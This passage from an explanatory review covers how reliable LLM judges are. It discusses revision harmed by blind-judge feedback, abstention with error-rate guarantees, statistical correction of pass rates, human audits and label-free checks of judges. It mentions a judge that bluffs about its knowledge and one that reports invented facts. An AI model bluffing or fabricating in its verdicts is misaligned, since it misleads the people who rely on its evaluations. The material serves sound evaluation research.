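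On IFEval, the models fixed 90 requirements when given the blind judge's reports and 98 when told only to revise. But with the reports, they also broke 331 requirements that they had already met, compared with 56 without. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as defects, and the models broke the other 146 while making other changes. In a three-round test on 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

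The blind judge in this test was given only the response. In a follow-up, Kumar and colleagues also gave it the user's request with the requirements removed, as if they were in separate instructions hidden from it. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On HaluEval, where the judge had the question but not the source, the loss was 3.7 points, about the same as the 3.0 points lost when the model was told only to revise. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest when the judge is not given the requirements.

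Hegde's rule helps explain why an instruction to revise helped on IFEval but did so much damage in mathematics. Telling a model to revise everything is like using a detector that flags everything, so the precision is simply the share of outputs that are wrong. The published counts imply these approximate rates:

| | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items repaired | 37% | 31% |
| Correct items damaged | 4% | 26% |
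| Break-even precision | 10% | 45% |
| Actual share wrong | 16% | 12% |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can recheck a requirement by rereading the request, but has nothing new to consult when it rechecks a finished calculation.

Even judges that saw the task did not always give useful feedback. Feedback from the informed Gemini judge slightly lowered the mathematics score, while feedback from an informed Claude Haiku 4.5 judge raised scores on all three tests by 6 to 16 points. Feedback from a blind Haiku judge lowered all three scores. Acting on only the blind Gemini judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss on IFEval from 10.1 to 3.8 points.

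### Abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

A system can also leave doubtful cases undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a judge of factual answers that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The uncertainty is calculated from the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible verdicts, and the threshold is set using a sample of labeled answers.

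For each possible threshold, the method counts how many verdicts the judge would give on the labelled sample and how many of them would be wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the method uses a *Clopper–Pearson bound*, an upper limit that the true error rate exceeds at most 5% of the time. If 10 of 200 verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 5% but the bound is just over 8%, so the threshold would meet a 10% target but not a 5% one. Even with no errors, meeting a 5% target takes at least 59 verdicts, because a judge with a true error rate of 5% would get 58 right in a row about 5.1% of the time.

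When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges the answer again, with a separate threshold for the new verdict. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. Badshah and colleagues tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four collections, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers Qwen3-14B judged instead of abstaining.

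| Questions | Target error rate 10% | Target error rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 89% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 81% |

Searching greatly increased the share of answers the judge could rule on. Without it, the judge could rule on only 14% of the answers on Natural Questions with a target error rate of 20%. The average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and question set. Strict targets left many answers unjudged. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, the best judge ruled on only 21% of the answers.

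The guarantee applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs of thresholds on the same sample and could pick one that did well by luck. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. The guarantee also requires the live questions to resemble the labelled ones. Search results change over time, but when the researchers repeated the searches on two of the collections about three months later, the error rates stayed below their targets even though many of the pages were different.

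Another language model labeled the answers for the main results by comparing them with references, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those labels. The guarantee also applies only to the error rate across all the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts of "wrong" and 20 of "correct", and its only errors are 10 of the "correct" verdicts. Its overall error rate is 10%, but half of the answers it passed are wrong. A team that shows passed answers to users would need a separate error-rate target for those answers.

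### Correcting a pass rate

To estimate a model's accuracy, a team does not need every verdict to be right, because it can correct for known error rates. The pass rate *p* equals (1 − *d*) + *a*(*d* − *f*), so the true accuracy is

*a* = (*p* − (1 − *d*))/(*d* − *f*).

The example detector passes 865 of 1,000 answers, so the formula gives (0.865 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.95, which is the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests that misclassify some patients.

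In practice, *d* and *f* are estimates from a labelled sample, and dividing by *d* − *f* magnifies their errors. Lee and colleagues, who analysed how pass rates overstate and understate accuracy, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the number of judged answers is very large, the standard error is approximately

√[(1 − *a*)²*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*_w + *a*²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*_c] / (*d* − *f*),

where *m*_w and *m*_c are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled sample.

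Suppose people label 200 random answers and find 10 wrong and 190 correct. With the example detector, the corrected accuracy of 95% would have a margin of about 6 points either way. The labels alone also give 95%, with a margin of only about 3 points, so the team would do better to ignore the detector. A detector that caught 95% of wrong answers and flagged 2% of correct ones would help, because it would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

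*Prediction-powered inference* avoids much of this problem by starting from the human labels. It takes the accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it by

*λ* × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate on the labelled answers).

The method chooses *λ* to reduce uncertainty, so a poor judge gets little weight. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), its intervals remained reliable as the judge got worse. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates accuracy and the judge's error rates together, using the labels to restrict those error rates to a plausible range. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when combined with grouping answers by the judge's confidence.

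Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a model's error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the judge's flag rate. With the example detector, a 5% error rate corresponds to a flag rate of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 13.5%. The team can then test whether the judge flags less than 13.5% of the answers, with a margin for sampling error.

### Error rates from another model or task

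Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves money on labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of wrong answers changes but *d* and *f* do not. It fails if the new wrong answers are harder to detect, as they were after the self-play training in Zhou's experiment, or if the new correct ones look more suspicious.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error. Let *d*₀ and *f*₀ be the measured rates, and *d*₁ and *f*₁ the rates that apply to the new outputs. Putting the new pass rate into the correction with the old rates, then subtracting the true accuracy, gives

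bias = [*a*(*f*₀ − *f*₁) + (1 − *a*)(*d*₀ − *d*₁)]/(*d*₀ − *f*₀).

If the example detector's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15%, its pass rate falls to 81.75%. A team that still uses 10% will estimate an accuracy of 88.2% instead of the true 95%. With a weaker judge whose measured discrimination was 0.1, the same 5-point rise would cause an error of 47.5 points in the estimate.

Fiedler found such differences between two models answering the same questions. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and its discrimination was 0.382 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.094 for Gemma 3 12B's. When the judge's rates on one model's answers were used to correct the results for both, the comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Measuring the rates separately for each model would have revealed the problem, but this requires much of the labelling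 that the team hoped to avoid.

The problem may be worse for agents, because their runs differ in length and structure. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of expert-labelled web agent runs. Three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. The analysis does not show that length caused the difference. Even so, correcting all agents' results with the same judge error rates could make an agent that takes more steps look less successful than it is.

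Ameur and colleagues then simulated a comparison of four agents. They corrected each agent's pass rate with the judge's exact average error rates, so the labelled sample added no error. The corrected estimates were still off by as much as 24.5 points, and they never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. In another simulation, they measured the judge's error rates separately for 48 types of run. Many types had too few labels, so the average error was still 18.8 points with 600 labels and 7.7 points with 4,800.

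### Auditing a random sample

A more reliable approach is to have people check a random sample of the outputs being assessed. Suppose a judge passes 865 of 1,000 outputs. People check 100 at random and find 9 correct outputs that the judge flagged and 1 wrong output that it passed. The judge's pass rate was therefore 8 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 86.5% + 8% = 94.5%. This doesn't assume that the judge's error rates match those on another set, because people measured its errors on a sample of these outputs.

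Ameur and colleagues use a more precise version of this calculation. A statistical model predicts whether each output is correct from the judge's verdict and features of the run, and the audit corrects the average prediction:

*a* ≈ average of [*m*ᵢ + (*A*ᵢ/*φ*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)].

Here *m*ᵢ is the prediction for output *i*, and *φ*ᵢ is the chance that a person checks it. *A*ᵢ is 1 if a person checks it and 0 otherwise, and *y*ᵢ is the person's label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If *φ*ᵢ is 10%, each checked output counts as ten outputs. On average, the correction cancels any error in the predictions. In the simulation with 48 types of run, checking a random 12% of the outputs kept the average error at about 2 points.

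Auditors must select outputs at random with known probabilities, and every output must have some chance of selection. If they check only flagged outputs, they will never find the errors that the judge missed. They also need to decide in advance when to stop, or use confidence intervals that allow for repeated checks of the results. In 200 simulated audits, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every output contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

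These results come from simulations with correct labels. In fields where experts disagree, the people checking the sample may first need to agree on what counts as an error.

### Testing a judge without labels

A pass rate alone cannot determine a model's accuracy, because it is one observed number that depends on three unknowns (*a*, *d* and *f*). A pass rate of 86.5% could come from a perfect judge and a model that is right 86.5% of the time, or from the example detector and a model that is right 95% of the time. Adding a second judge is not enough, because the team then has three observed numbers (each judge's pass rate and how often both pass an answer) but five unknowns.

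With three judges, there are seven observed numbers and seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues prove that the judges' accuracy can then be calculated if each judge is better than chance and their errors are independent given the correct verdict. Under those conditions, judges can agree more often than chance only because their verdicts depend on the truth, so their accuracy can be worked out from how strongly they agree.

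This reasoning fails when the judges share errors, because shared errors also produce agreement. In a simulation, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.85 to 3.43 points as the judges' errors became more dependent. Such dependence is common, and it appeared in the judges tested by Kohli and by Rao and Callison-Burch. A team cannot measure it from the same three judges' verdicts, so it needs other data, such as a labelled sample.

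*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement to prove a weaker conclusion, that at least one judge in a group falls short of a required accuracy, without assuming independence. Suppose one judge passes 90 of 100 answers and another passes 40. They must disagree on at least 50 answers, and one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge is wrong on 25 or more. The alarm gives no false warnings if each answer has one correct verdict. It cannot identify which judge is at fault, and it does not go off when both make the same mistakes.

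The logic of Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm is sound, but the paper's own example should not have triggered it. GPT-4 and a group of people each judged the same 25 pairs of replies, choosing the first reply, the second reply or a tie. The paper reports that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on each of the three labels, but its published counts allow one. If the first reply is better in 5 pairs, the second is better in 15 and the other 5 are ties, GPT-4 could be right on 4, 10 and 5 of these, respectively, and the people on 4, 15 and 3.

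*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes the *No-Data Algorithm*, which tests a single judge by challenging it. The judge labels an item and then produces a similar item that should get the same label for the same reasons. A verifier then chooses at random whether to compare the two items on the individual parts of each criterion or to check that the full set of criteria gives the same results for both. De Wynter proves that a judge bluffing about its knowledge passes *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^*r*, which is 1.6% for three rounds.

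The proof assumes that written criteria, and a rule for combining them, fully determine the correct label. De Wynter's result about label accuracy also assumes that the judge bluffs exactly when it labels an item wrongly, which may not hold for a judge that sincerely misunderstands a subject. The criteria must also be right, because the algorithm can only test whether the judge applies them.

De Wynter tried the method on chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, using GPT-4.1 as both judge and verifier. When GPT-4.1 had the criteria behind the human labels, it passed about 87% of the challenges and its labels were right 76.3% of the time. With a different set of criteria, it passed about 1% and its labels were right 51.5% of the time. The challenges therefore distinguished the more accurate labels from the less accurate ones. However, de Wynter had used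 labelled examples to choose the prompts, so this test did not show how well the method works without any labels.

The success rate on the challenges can also greatly overstate accuracy. In a test on strings of zeros and ones, a simple classifier passed every challenge but labelled only 62.2% of the strings correctly.

Simple checks can find judges that aren't working properly, even without labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, unusual disagreement and favouritism towards a judge's own model family. The checks revealed that some of the coach's replies had been cut off and that one judge reported invented facts that no other judge noticed. On six of seven measures, two of the judges that could run on local hardware agreed with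 the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. No dental expert had graded the replies, so the comparison could not show whether any judge was accurate.
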